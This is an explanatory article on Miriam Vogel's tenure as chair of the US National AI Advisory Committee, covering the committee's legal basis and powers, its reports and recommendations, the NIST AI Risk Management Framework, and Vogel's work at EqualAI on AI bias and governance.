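# Miriam Vogel as chair of the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee

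## The committee and the offices of chair and vice chair

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a group of outside experts that advises the US president on artificial intelligence (AI). It also advises the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office that coordinates federal work on AI. Its first members took their seats in April 2022. Miriam Vogel, president and chief executive of the nonprofit EqualAI, was the first chair, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, was vice chair. The committee can make recommendations but cannot make rules or give orders to agencies. The chair and vice chair had narrower powers than their titles suggest, because a government employee controlled the meetings and agendas.

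### Legal basis

The committee's legal basis is section 5104 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress included in the defence bill for fiscal year 2021. President Donald Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020. Both chambers voted to override the veto, and the bill became law on 1 January 2021, the date given in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. Some accounts wrongly credit Trump with signing the act.

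The act also created the National AI Initiative, a federal programme to keep the country ahead in AI research, lead the world in trustworthy AI, prepare the workforce, and coordinate the work of civilian, defence and intelligence agencies. NAIAC advises on that programme. Section 5104, which PolicyRisk's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* reproduces in full, lists thirteen subjects for advice. Some are administrative, such as the balance of funding across the initiative. Others are very broad, including American competitiveness, the state of the science "including progress toward artificial general intelligence", the effects of AI on jobs, legal responsibility when an AI system breaks the law, and whether the initiative deals adequately with ethical, safety and security issues.

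The committee must report to the president and to ten committees of Congress at least once every three years. Congress wanted the first report within a year of the act, by 1 January 2022. The committee still had no members then, and its first report came out in May 2023.

NAIAC also falls under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law on how the government takes advice from outside groups. Congress exempted the committee from section 14 of the law, which ends most advisory committees after two years unless they are renewed. NAIAC is therefore a standing body, although its charter needs periodic renewal.

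### The appointments of 2022

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the committee and called for nominations in September 2021. On 14 April 2022, the U.S. Department of Commerce named 27 members, with Vogel as chair and Manyika as vice chair. The members came from companies, universities, nonprofits and a trade union body, and each received a three-year term. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, administered the committee.

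The committee first met on 4 May 2022. Some accounts say it had 26 members then, but in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the director of NIST introduces 27. The lower figure fits the following spring, when NAIAC (2023) listed 26 members in its first-year report. The member missing from that list is Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation, who had taken charge of a working group at the first meeting.

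Vogel announced five working groups that day, on trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, competitiveness and international cooperation. Each member joined two of them, according to FedScoop's *National AI Advisory Committee establishes 5 working groups*. Vogel also formally established a subcommittee on AI and law enforcement, though its members' terms did not begin until April 2023. MeriTalk reported that Raimondo told the members the department needed their "time and effort" and that attending meetings would not be enough.

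### What the chair could and could not do

Setting up the law enforcement subcommittee is the only task that section 5104 assigns to the chair by name. Two versions of NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* define the rest of the office. The September 2021 version applied when Vogel took office, and the version of 13 September 2024 covered only the last months of her chairmanship.

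Under both versions, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the chair and vice chair from among the members. The secretary also appoints the members, so the chair has no formal say over who sits on the committee. The Designated Federal Officer, a NIST employee picked by the director of NIST, controls the meetings. This officer calls or approves every meeting, prepares and approves every agenda, attends throughout, and can adjourn a meeting in the public interest. The officer can also chair meetings if the president so directs. In these matters, the chair has only a right to be consulted when the officer calls a meeting.

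NAIAC can act only with a quorum, which is a simple majority of the members who have no conflict of interest in the matter, or half if the number of members is even. The roll at the meeting of 22 February 2024 had 24 names, so 12 members without a conflict could have conducted business.

NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) for that day illustrate the chair's work. After a NIST official opened the meeting, Vogel introduced the agenda and invited members to discuss the first of four documents from the law enforcement subcommittee. Farhang Heydari, a subcommittee member, invited discussion of the next two. Vogel moved the vote on all four and had one vote, like every other member. Subcommittees cannot send advice to the president or to NIST directly, so these votes decided whether the documents went any further.

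A chair in this position has influence mostly through persuasion, setting the order of discussion, and dealing with NIST and the White House. The working groups did most of the drafting, and the roster in NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025) doesn't list Vogel or Manyika as a leader or member of any group. The charter required only two meetings a year. NAIAC's page lists two for 2022, but ten for 2023 and another ten between January and September 2024, including briefings and listening sessions.

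### Terms, money and the length of Vogel's tenure

Most of the rules in the 2024 charter already applied in 2022. Members received no pay, only travel expenses, and the Designated Federal Officer had the same powers. NIST did change some terms:

| Term | 2021 charter | 2024 charter |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure of chair and vice chair | Two years, adjustable by the secretary | Up to two years, adjustable by the secretary |
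| Members' terms | Three years | Usually three years, with one or two possible |
| Size of the committee | At least 9 | 9 to 35 |
| Yearly operating cost to NIST | About $300,000 | About $750,000 |
| NIST staff (full-time equivalent) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Life of the charter | Three years | Four years |

The operating cost covers travel, meetings and contractors. Even the larger sum is small for a committee with thirteen subjects to address, which helps explain why the committee relied so heavily on volunteers with full-time jobs elsewhere.

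Two-year terms starting in April 2022 would have ended in April 2024. But a January 2025 copy of NAIAC's page lists Vogel and Manyika in office from April 2022 to April 2025, the same dates as their terms as members, and Vogel was still presiding in July 2024. Raimondo most likely used her discretion to let both officers serve until their memberships ended, but the page includes no order extending their tenure. The April 2025 date was a scheduled end, since the copy was made before then.

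### Conflicts of interest and the disclaimer

Many members worked for companies with a direct stake in federal AI policy, so it matters which conflict-of-interest rules applied to them. That depends on the capacity in which each member serves. A member whom the secretary appoints for individual expertise is a special government employee, a legal category for part-time and temporary advisers, and is subject to federal conflict-of-interest law. A member who sits on behalf of a particular interest is a representative. The Designated Federal Officer tells each member which category applies. NAIAC's public roster does not list these categories, so it does not show which rules applied to Vogel and Manyika.

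The 2024 charter requires special government employees to file a confidential financial disclosure report every year and complete ethics training. The 2021 charter does not state these requirements, although it also provided for members to serve as special government employees, which made them subject to conflict-of-interest law. The Federal Register's *Call for Nominations To Serve on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021) already barred registered lobbyists from serving in an individual capacity.

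Members with a conflict of interest recuse themselves from votes, as two did in February 2024. Ashley Llorens of Microsoft did not vote on a recommendation that federal police agencies disclose more of their use of common commercial AI products, and Ayanna Howard of Ohio State University did not vote on one about secrecy for sensitive police work. Manyika and Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services both voted on the commercial-products recommendation. The minutes record no reasons for any of these choices, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how strictly members applied the rules. NIST scheduled a presentation on ethics and conflict decisions before the next large round of votes, on 2 May 2024.

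Both charters also require members who mention their NAIAC membership while speaking for themselves to add that the views are their own and do not represent the committee, NIST, the president or a list of other federal bodies. At a Brookings Institution event in April 2023, the day after the committee had met to discuss its first report, the moderator introduced Vogel and other members as experts who were not speaking for NAIAC (Brookings, 2023). Vogel's speeches and articles from those years are therefore evidence of her own views, or of EqualAI's, and only documents that the members adopted together are evidence of the committee's.

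### James Manyika as vice chair

The vice chair performs the chair's duties when the chair is absent. If the office of chair becomes vacant, the vice chair takes over until the secretary appoints a successor. The charter gives the vice chair no other duties. Vogel was chair for the whole period up to January 2025, so the vice chair never had to fill a vacancy in that time.

NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists Manyika as senior vice president at Google and president for research, technology and society. His portfolio has since grown. *Commissioner — James Manyika*, a profile from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes him as leading Google Research and Google Labs, among other units. He also co-chaired the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, so for a time he held senior posts on a national and an international advisory body while running research at one of the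 companies most affected by their advice.

There is little evidence of what he did as vice chair. He and Vogel led the discussion of working methods at the first meeting. In February 2024 he attended by video link and voted for two of the four documents from the law enforcement subcommittee, with edits. The minutes record him as "not present" for the other two votes. NAIAC's *Listening Session Minutes* (2024) lists six members for 10 July, when civil rights and disability groups addressed the committee, and he is not among them. Most other members were also absent from that session, which was held to hear from the public.

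Manyika had a larger part in the plan for the 2 May 2024 meeting. NAIAC's *Final Meeting Agenda* (2024) lists him and Vogel together for the opening remarks, the discussion of the second-year report and the close. Manyika was also due to brief the committee, alongside two colleagues, on the UN body's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. An agenda does not prove attendance. The draft agenda for 28 January 2025 (NAIAC, 2025) lists only Vogel for the chair's opening and closing slots.

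Manyika's one clear first-hand statement about the committee is the letter to the president at the front of the first-year report. He signed it jointly with Vogel, so nothing in it can be attributed to him alone. Evidence is limited partly because readers must write to NIST for agendas or minutes, according to NAIAC's *Archived Information* (2025), a NIST list of the committee's published work. Two sets of minutes are too few to show whether Manyika was an active or an absent vice chair.

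### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Much of the committee's vocabulary comes from the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 on instructions from Congress. The framework is a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, from design through to use. NIST does not inspect the organisations that adopt it and cannot fine those that ignore it.

The framework divides the work into four functions. Take an employer that wants software to rank job applicants:

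- Govern means settling who is responsible. The employer writes its rules for AI, names the people who can approve or stop the software, and trains its staff. This function runs through the other three.
- Map means working out the setting and what could go wrong. The employer defines what the software is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, such as applicants with disabilities whose work histories look unusual.
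- Measure means testing for those problems, for instance by comparing error rates between groups of applicants, and repeating the tests once the software is in use.
- Manage means acting on the results. The employer ranks the risks and then fixes the software, limits its use, accepts what remains or drops the product.

The framework also contains the definition of trustworthy AI that NAIAC adopted for its first-year report. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, meaning that it does its intended job consistently. It is safe, secure against attack and able to recover from failure. Someone is accountable for it, and the people who need information about it can get it. Users can find out how it reached a result and what the result means. It protects privacy, and its makers have dealt with harmful bias.

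These properties can conflict. In early 2024, for example, a NAIAC working group considered the tension between limits on collecting personal data and the need for data on race and gender to check whether government services treat people equally. The framework has no formula for settling such conflicts and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, so two employers could follow all four functions and reach opposite decisions about the same hiring software.

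## Vogel's case for responsible and trustworthy AI

The NIST framework is voluntary, so its effect depends on organisations choosing to adopt it or something like it. Much of Vogel's public work has gone into persuading them to do so. She argues that AI already shapes important decisions about people, that it can discriminate without anyone intending it, and that companies can prevent much of the harm through ordinary management. On Pondering AI, a podcast by the software company SAS, she called herself "AI net positive", provided that AI widens opportunity and does not spread discrimination.

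### Present harms and hidden bias

In the summer of 2023, seven technology companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on AI safety. Vogel said on Washington AI Network's *Episode 2* (2023) that these were only a start, and that they mostly concerned future, more powerful systems. She took the risks of those systems seriously, but said AI was already affecting who got a job, a loan or a correct diagnosis.

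Such harms can be hard to notice. Vogel (2021), in *Testimony of Miriam Vogel*, told a House task force that a few lines of code could undo decades of progress towards equal opportunity, and that the people responsible might not realise it. Many AI systems learn from records of past decisions. If lenders used to refuse applicants from certain neighbourhoods, a system trained on their records can learn that pattern and apply it to every application. The system can discriminate by race even without data on race, because an address can act as a substitute.

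Vogel's working theory is that bias can enter an AI system at every "human touch point", from choosing the problem to design, data collection, development and testing. The makers of a hiring tool might, for example, define a good employee as one who stayed for five years, which would count against people who left to look after children. Each decision is also a chance to catch a mistake, so Vogel wants checks at every stage, made by a wide range of people. In Brookings' *The Future of AI* (2023), the transcript of the April 2023 panel, she said "study after study" had found that more diverse teams build better AI, but she named none.

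Vogel has better evidence that biased systems exist. *Is Your Use of AI Violating the Law?* (Vogel, Chertoff and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that mortgage algorithms were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than white ones. It also describes a health care algorithm that led to some patients receiving less care because of their race and class, and a recruiting tool that a large technology company abandoned because it could not remove the gender bias. These cases show that AI can reproduce discrimination on a large scale, but not how common the problem is or whether the systems did worse than the people who made the same decisions before.

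### The cancer-screening example

In the August 2023 interview, Vogel praised AI tools for early cancer screening, which she said had success rates of 88% and higher. But she wanted to know which patients those rates applied to. If the developer tested a tool mostly on white men, a doctor might trust a negative result for a patient on whom the tool works less well, and miss a cancer.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 1,000 people with cancer are screened, and that 800 of them belong to the group that dominated the tool's training data:

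| Patients with cancer | Number | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 800 | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| Everyone else | 200 | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 | 140 | 86% |

The overall rate is the average weighted by group size, or 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. A doctor who knew only that figure would expect the tool to miss 14% of cancers. It misses 30% of cancers in patients outside the majority, three times the majority's rate. These patients account for 43% of the missed cancers, though they have only a fifth of all the cancers. If the developer had tested only the majority group, it would have reported 90% and seen no sign of a gap.

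Vogel's remedy is to record who took part in the tests and tell later users which groups the success rate applies to. The tests need enough patients from each group to give a reliable rate. In a test with 100 cancers and the same mix, only 20 would come from the smaller group, and detecting two more of those would raise the group's success rate from 70% to 80%. A developer may therefore have to recruit extra patients from smaller groups.

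### Existing law

Vogel often argues that AI is already regulated. She made the case at length with Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, and two other co-authors in the 2024 law review article. It argues that existing law covers AI in many fields, including consumer protection, civil rights, privacy, intellectual property and contracts. For instance, an employer that unlawfully rejects disabled applicants breaks the Americans with Disabilities Act whether a manager or a program made the decision. Vogel's example is a voice system that cannot understand a person with a speech impediment. She added that the Justice Department had promised to enforce civil rights law even where a company neither intended nor knew of the discrimination.

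According to Axios' *Companies carry more liability for AI than they realize* (2024), Vogel said many companies wrongly think either that nobody is liable for their use of generative AI or that only its developer is. On Pondering AI, she went further and said the user "will be found liable". That is too strong as a general rule. According to the Axios article, AI raises complex questions about who is responsible for harm, and the courts will probably settle most of them.

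In August 2023, Vogel acknowledged that a law can apply to AI and still leave a company unsure what to do. She said that courts had reached conflicting results and that judges needed help understanding the technology. She also said that AI litigation had grown about a hundredfold in a year, which was probably a slip. Vogel and colleagues later gave a much lower figure from Stanford's AI Index: just over 100 cases in the United States in 2022, 6.5 times as many as in 2016.

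Vogel does not think existing law is enough. The article calls new regulation necessary, and in 2021 she asked Congress to go beyond voluntary good practice. She supported a legal requirement that AI used in pivotal functions be open to audit, and wanted routine outside audits with public results. She also suggested that companies give regulators an outline of how they govern AI and name the person in charge.

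### Deserving trust

Vogel says that AI must deserve people's trust as well as win it. One of her examples is a Nikon camera that wrongly registered Asian users' open eyes as closed. The company had apparently not tested it on enough Asian faces, and the fault gave customers good reason to doubt the product. At a minimum, she said, a company should disclose what a system is for and whose appearance or speech it can and cannot recognize properly.

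Vogel argued on Pondering AI that regulation can help for the same reason, since people board planes and drive on motorways partly because they know common safety rules exist. The rules can vary from place to place, as speed limits do. She also warned that a label describing an AI system goes out of date as the system changes, and that a school district and a business customer may need different explanations.

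This leaves out people who never chose to use the system. When the host of the August 2023 interview asked how a job applicant would know whether to trust an employer's software, Vogel said certification seals would come eventually. Until then, applicants depend largely on what employers decide to tell them.

### EqualAI and its work with companies

Robert LoCascio, founder and chief executive of LivePerson, which sells software for conversations with customers, launched EqualAI in June 2018. EqualAI originally targeted gender bias. LivePerson's announcement, *Business Leaders Call For New Ethical Standards Within AI* (2018), lists the media entrepreneur Arianna Huffington and the Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales among the supporters.

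Vogel became the first executive director that December. According to LivePerson's *Former White House Official and Associate Deputy Attorney General Miriam Vogel* (2018), she had led President Barack Obama's Equal Pay Task Force and the creation of implicit bias training for federal law enforcement officers. She has since said that bias in AI is an old problem in a new medium and that many of the old solutions still apply.

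EqualAI works with companies, policymakers and lawyers. Often its first task is to convince a company that it uses AI at all. Vogel tells doubtful executives to ask their human resources department, and says that they always come back having found some. In 2021 EqualAI and the World Economic Forum started a badge programme that trains senior executives in responsible AI governance. EqualAI also offers a pledge, a checklist for evaluating data, and a framework with five "pillars":

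- bring a wider range of people into AI careers
- hire and promote according to the company's values
- examine the data
- test the AI
- involve people whom the development team or the data left out

In March 2023, two months after NIST published its framework, EqualAI (2023) released an algorithmic impact assessment. The tool is meant to help organisations apply NIST's guidance on finding and managing bias by working out what to ask about their own systems. Because organisations assess themselves, the result depends on how honestly and thoroughly they answer.

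That October, EqualAI published practices gathered from participants in its programme, including executives from PepsiCo, Salesforce, Verizon and Amazon Web Services. It defined responsible AI as "safe, inclusive, and effective for all possible end users", a standard that no practical amount of testing could fully confirm. Axios' *Practical steps for companies to do AI right* (2023) noted that more than 40 other organisations, frameworks and papers already covered the subject, and that another might just "add to the clutter". Vogel replied that the NIST framework helps with much of the practical work "but not all of the way".

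Companies also help fund EqualAI. LivePerson, Verizon and SAS were corporate members in 2022. Impala's *EQUALAI INC*, an entry in an online database of nonprofits, lists EqualAI's mission as promoting the "common interest" of companies that create or use AI. The entry is a secondary source, but its wording fits an organisation that tries to improve companies' conduct by working with them.

### "Good AI hygiene"

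Vogel uses the phrase "good AI hygiene" for the routine work that any organisation should do if it relies on AI for important decisions. In the August 2023 interview she promised five steps, but named only three (a framework, an accountable leader and documentation) before the conversation moved on. The other two are most likely testing and auditing. Firth-Butterfield and Vogel (2022), in *5 ways to avoid artificial intelligence bias with 'responsible AI'*, describe both alongside accountability and documentation, and use the hygiene phrase for routine testing. On that reading, the five steps are:

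1. Adopt a framework. The organisation decides what it will use AI for, what would make it stop, and who takes those decisions.
2. Put a senior executive in charge. This person answers questions and complaints, and makes sure that someone deals with new problems.
3. Test at set stages. Staff check the system during development, at launch and in use, with more testing where the risk is higher.
4. Write down the results. The records cover where the data came from, which groups it under-represents, and what the tests did and did not examine. Later users, including a company that licenses or buys the system, can then see its limits.
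5. Audit regularly. Auditors put hypothetical cases through the system, such as invented job applicants who differ only in sex, and look for unjustified differences. The audit also leaves a record for a regulator or a court.

The list is a reconstruction, and Vogel has grouped her advice in other ways. The 2022 article's "top 5" is principles, a framework, putting the framework into practice, training and questionnaires. The second step is the most constant. In VentureBeat's *Responsible AI must be a priority now*, Vogel explained that without support from top executives, a company will neither set up a governance framework nor pay for one.

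Like the NIST framework, the steps tell a company how to organise its decisions, but not how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

### Four reasons for companies

At Brookings, Vogel listed the reasons that EqualAI gives companies for caring about trustworthy AI:

- Employees do not want to take part in harmful AI, so good practice helps a company keep them.
- Lawsuits have begun, and regulators have warned of more enforcement.
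- A product that works for more kinds of people has a wider market.
- Customers who do not trust a company's AI will not buy it, and a failure can damage the whole brand.

Vogel called trust the "bottom line". She gave no figures for any of the four reasons, and their strength varies from case to case. The camera example supports the third and fourth well, because customers could see the fault and buy another brand. A job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects isn't a customer and may never find out. In such cases, the legal reason matters most, and it depends on a regulator or a claimant discovering what happened. The outside audits that Vogel had earlier supported would help with this problem.

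### Speaking as chair and as head of EqualAI

At Brookings, Vogel carefully followed the charter's disclaimer rule and described her two jobs as "two separate hats". On trustworthy AI, she explained why the committee had relied on NIST's work, then said she was changing roles before giving EqualAI's four reasons. When a lawyer asked who was cataloguing the harms of AI, she said she had no answer from the committee and offered her argument about existing law as EqualAI's view.

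One questioner asked Vogel about repealing Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. She replied that the committee had not discussed repeal because it was a matter for legislation and the committee's audience was the president and the White House.

Elsewhere, the line between Vogel's EqualAI and committee roles was less clear. In the August 2023 interview, she moved between EqualAI's tools and the committee's proposals without marking the shift. LivePerson's press release *Business leaders commemorate anniversary of EqualAI and its new leadership role* (2022) presented the chairmanship as EqualAI's, although Vogel said at Brookings that each committee member was appointed individually. EqualAI's standard description of itself in March 2023 also mentioned that she chaired the committee.

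Susan Gonzales of the nonprofit AIandYou and Reggie Townsend of SAS also belonged to both the committee and EqualAI's leadership. Both sat beside Vogel at Brookings, where the moderator introduced them only by their main jobs. When a speaker said which role they were speaking in, the audience knew whose view it was hearing, but the committee and EqualAI were still not independent of each other.

### From reducing bias to wider adoption

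EqualAI's description of its purpose has changed considerably since 2018. The newer wording appears in a January 2025 press release (EqualAI, 2025) and in *5 Questions with EqualAI's President & CEO Miriam Vogel*, an interview that Partnership on AI, another AI nonprofit, published in early 2026.

| Date | Stated purpose or work | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Ending gender bias in the engineering of AI | LivePerson |
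| August 2022 | Reducing unconscious bias in the development and use of AI | LivePerson |
| March 2023 | Reducing unconscious bias by promoting responsible AI governance | EqualAI |
| January 2025 | Helping institutions adopt governance frameworks that encourage innovation and responsible AI adoption | EqualAI |
| Early 2026 | Helping organisations and policymakers put governance frameworks into practice | Partnership on AI |

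The description no longer mentioned bias by 2025, but Vogel had already raised many of the newer themes in her 2021 testimony. She called EqualAI "AI net-positive", recommended governance frameworks and asked for more computing education in schools. Bias was also still prominent in the 2024 law review article. The emphasis changed more than the underlying argument did, and EqualAI's January 2025 release does not explain the new wording.

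That release announced an AI literacy initiative with a podcast series, a website of teaching materials, workshops and meetings. One stated aim was to support "broader AI adoption". On Pondering AI, Vogel described literacy as knowing that a system contains AI, what that could mean, and how to check that it is safe and effective for the person using it. She doesn't expect everyone to become a computer scientist. She also agreed that people should be able to decide when not to use AI. The initiative grew into a tour of American cities, and Georgetown Law's *Preparing America for the AI Economy* (2026) advertised a national summit with EqualAI for 15 September 2026.

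### Vogel's views since 2025

Vogel's book *Governing the Machine* came out on 28 October 2025. EqualAI's *Governing the Machine Book Launch* (2025) lists her co-authors as Paul Dongha, who leads responsible AI at the bank NatWest, and Ray Eitel-Porter of Accenture and Jesus College, Cambridge. In its description of the book, the publisher starts by saying that public trust in AI is low, then tells companies to adopt a responsible approach and to let customers, employees and investors know about it.

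In Tech Brew's *This AI safety leader says it's a mistake to think of AI* (2025), Vogel described nine categories of fears about AI, including privacy, false answers, environmental damage and lost jobs. (Tech Brew still called her the committee's chair, five months after her term was due to end.) Vogel thinks such fears are reasonable and wants companies to discuss them openly, together with the benefits. But she also said that people who deliberately avoid AI will hold themselves back. This assumes that the benefits outweigh the objections, which some of the people she hopes to persuade doubt. A student who avoids AI because of its environmental impact, for example, may understand the technology well.

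Her advice to companies has become more urgent. She told Tech Brew that an organisation often needs 18 months to two years to build a governance system, so one that waits for new state laws or court rulings would start too late. In January 2026, EqualAI brought the same message to company directors, who oversee how managers find, reduce and report risks, in its *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026).

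Vogel now presents AI governance as a source of commercial advantage. She told Partnership on AI that it would become "competitive infrastructure", and that boards and investors increasingly see good governance as a sign of resilience. She described a company that named an owner for each AI system and set rules for escalating problems before it used AI widely. When a similar company suffered a public incident, the prepared company could quickly reassure its board, investors and regulators. Vogel named neither company, so outsiders cannot check the story or tell whether the preparation made the AI safer.

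## What the committee produced and how Vogel presented it

NAIAC advised the government, whereas Vogel's audience at EqualAI is mainly companies. The committee's members worked for very different employers and had to approve its advice before issuing it. Between May 2023 and January 2025, they produced two annual reports, 19 shorter sets of recommendations and ten priorities for the second Trump administration. The Biden administration did several things the committee had asked for, but there is little evidence that it acted because of the committee.

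### The first-year report

The five working groups spent their first year hearing from federal agencies and outside experts and drafting proposals. Members discussed the draft report in public on 25 April 2023. The final version is dated May 2023 but was announced on 22 June, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023).

NAIAC arranged its 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions under four themes:

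| Theme | Objectives | Actions | Example of an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | 5 | 10 | Give agencies enough money to enforce civil rights law where AI is involved |
| Research and development | 3 | 3 | Create an observatory to measure progress in AI worldwide |
| Workforce | 2 | 6 | Modernise federal data on the labour market |
| International cooperation | 4 | 5 | Form a coalition of countries to use AI against climate change |

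The fifth working group, on competitiveness, has no theme of its own. Vogel said at Brookings that it focused on coordination across the executive branch, and proposals for such coordination make up much of the first theme.

In their letter to President Joe Biden, Vogel and Manyika wrote that governance must start by weighing an AI system's risks and benefits for a particular use and audience, before anyone decides whether to build or use it. The letter acknowledged that the report left out AI in criminal justice, because the law enforcement subcommittee's members had only just been appointed. The report represents the committee's consensus, but four members attached a separate statement.

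### What the committee asked for in 2023

The first recommendation was wider use of the NIST framework. Members wanted Biden to order at least three agencies to adopt it and report within a year on the benefits, the difficulties and whether other agencies should follow. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) or a similar body would then organise a review of the results. To encourage companies to adopt the framework, the committee suggested that agencies could buy AI only from contractors that had adopted it or something similar, and could attach conditions to federal funding. The framework would remain legally voluntary, but companies that wanted government work would have a strong reason to follow it.

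Another recommendation supported the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed national pool of computing power, data and testing facilities. Many universities, small businesses and nonprofits cannot afford the computing that advanced AI research needs. NAIAC endorsed the plan that a federal task force had published in January 2023 after spending 18 months designing the resource.

Vogel made the financial case for NAIRR in her August 2023 interview with Washington AI Network, with a comparison she credited to Jack Clark, a committee member and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The American proposal would cost $2.6 billion over about five years. The United Kingdom had just announced about £1 billion for similar purposes, and an equivalent share of the American economy would be $9.9 billion. (The transcript gives the British total as "124 billion", almost certainly a slip for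 $1.24 billion.) The comparison covers only public money, not the two countries' total spending on AI.

The committee also thought that too few people in the White House were coordinating AI policy. The National AI Initiative Office had lacked a director since August 2022, and for most of its existence had the equivalent of three full-time staff. Members asked for a director and at least six permanent employees. They also proposed two additions:

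- A Chief Responsible AI Officer would promote trustworthy AI across the agencies and help them follow a common strategy.
- An Emerging Technology Council, possibly led by the vice president, would bring together cabinet secretaries and senior White House staff. It would give equal weight to civil rights, the economy and national security.

Members left much of the design open. The new officer could sit in OMB or the initiative office, and the council could be permanent or last only until existing offices were stronger.

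### Vogel's account of the mandate

At Brookings, Vogel called the mandate "both narrow and broad". It covered a broad range of subjects, but on what she called a strict reading its audience was narrow, because the committee's advice was for the president and the White House. She gave this as the reason the committee had not discussed repealing Section 230.

The committee didn't apply this reading consistently. The 2020 act requires it to report to Congress too, and the first-year report names members of Congress among its intended readers, along with AI developers and policymakers in general. Some proposals also touched on legislation. Members wanted immigration reform to keep more foreign AI specialists in the country, and NAIAC later illustrated the problem with the annual cap of 65,000 on most new H-1B work visas, which only Congress can raise. Legal responsibility for AI was among the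 committee's thirteen subjects, so members could have discussed Section 230. The law didn't require them to leave it out, though doing so was reasonable for a committee with so much to cover.

In August 2023, Vogel made NAIAC sound closer to Biden than it was. She called it a "Presidential commission" and said the Commerce Department had presented its members and the president had "authorized" them. The secretary of commerce appoints the members after consulting other senior officials, and neither the act nor the charter requires the president's approval. The phrase "Presidential commission" does have some basis, because federal law calls any advisory committee that advises the president a presidential advisory committee.

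She also described it as "absolutely bipartisan". That fairly describes its origin, since both parties supported the act and Congress passed it before Biden took office. The description is harder to apply to its membership, because a Democratic administration chose everyone who served under Vogel.

Vogel often stressed urgency. She said at Brookings that a committee with three-year terms might not normally publish recommendations in its first year, but that some things "had to be said this year", in time for the budget. The first-year report still came more than a year after the act's deadline.

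### Shorter documents in the second year

A questioner at Brookings who had watched the previous day's meeting said Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wanted the committee to produce more, and faster. Vogel agreed that the committee could not wait for another annual report. She said the next year's work would cover education, international collaboration, inclusion, the workforce, human rights and generative AI.

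The committee reorganised itself to do this. It announced nine focus areas in June 2023 and later settled on five working groups, which NAIAC lists in an undated summary of its impact:

- AI education and awareness
- international collaboration
- AI futures, including preparedness and competitiveness
- safety, trust and rights
- work and the workforce

Members also began holding public sessions nearly every month and voting on individual documents as they were ready. NIST's *NAIAC*, a dated list of the committee's publications, includes ten recommendations from August to December 2023. Their subjects include government purchasing, AI literacy, careers and a rights-respecting way to use the NIST framework. All six subjects Vogel had named appear on the list in some form. She had also said that the committee planned to take up the energy use of large AI models, but neither energy nor the environment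 appears in any title on the list.

One of the committee's November 2023 recommendations was for adverse event reporting, which is already used in medicine. A drug can pass its trials and still harm some patients, so doctors and manufacturers report bad reactions to a regulator, which looks for patterns. The committee wanted similar reports to reveal emerging risks from AI. They could help in cases like Vogel's cancer-screening example, where a developer's tests miss a fault that affects a smaller group, but only if someone notices the harm.

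The committee issued two formal statements that autumn. In October it said that concern about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) should not distract from AI's existing risks and opportunities, a view close to Vogel's own. In November it supported Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October.

### The May 2024 findings on AI safety

By early 2024, governments were setting up AI safety institutes without agreeing on what "AI safety" covered. NIST had launched the American one in November 2023. On 5 March, NAIAC heard from two expert panels that included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several universities. It published its conclusions in *AI Safety* (2024).

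The first finding was that safety depends on both the technology and the people and institutions around it. A self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians with darker skin has a technical fault, but a language model that helps a criminal by writing a convincing fraudulent email may be working as designed. The members compared AI with Chernobyl and the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed in 1907, because organisational failures contributed to both disasters.

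The members found that safety accounted for only about 2% of AI research, and they considered the evidence for catastrophic risks from the AI of early 2024 "largely speculative". They also considered existing tests too narrow. One review had found that 86% of evaluations of generative AI measured what a system could do, and few measured how people used it or how it affected society.

The committee therefore recommended that the safety institute cover both near-term and long-term risks, from simple automated decisions to the most advanced models. It also recommended that the government pay for much more research into measuring those risks, especially their social side. This broad scope made it easier for people with different worries to agree, but the document does not rank the risks. That leaves open the hardest practical question, which is what an institute with a limited budget should study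 first.

Six members, from Salesforce, Microsoft, IBM, the AI company Vera, Stanford University and the research institute Data & Society, contributed to the document. Vogel and Manyika are not listed as contributors, so the findings show what the committee agreed on under Vogel's leadership and reflect her own views only indirectly.

### Ten priorities for the Trump administration

On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump returned to office, the committee voted for a draft report to the new administration. NAIAC (2025) set out ten priorities:

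| Priority | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Workforce | Hold a summit of federal, state and local governments, and coordinate help for workers whom AI displaces |
| Awareness and literacy | Run a national campaign to teach the basics of AI |
| Education | Write a version of the NIST framework for schools, and hold events to develop and test teaching tools |
| Science | Plan AI funding across the research agencies |
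| Health | Improve the use of health data, and revive a federal task force on health technology |
| Government | Fully staff the National AI Initiative Office, and create a common system for evaluating AI models |
| Small businesses, entrepreneurs and nonprofits | Set up a task force to collect practical examples and tools |
| Governance | Fund the AI Safety Institute, publish security guidelines, and work towards international agreement |
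| AI for the American people | Ask the public for its priorities, and start an ambitious project on one of them |
| Law enforcement | Set up a White House task force against AI-enabled threats to people's digital safety |

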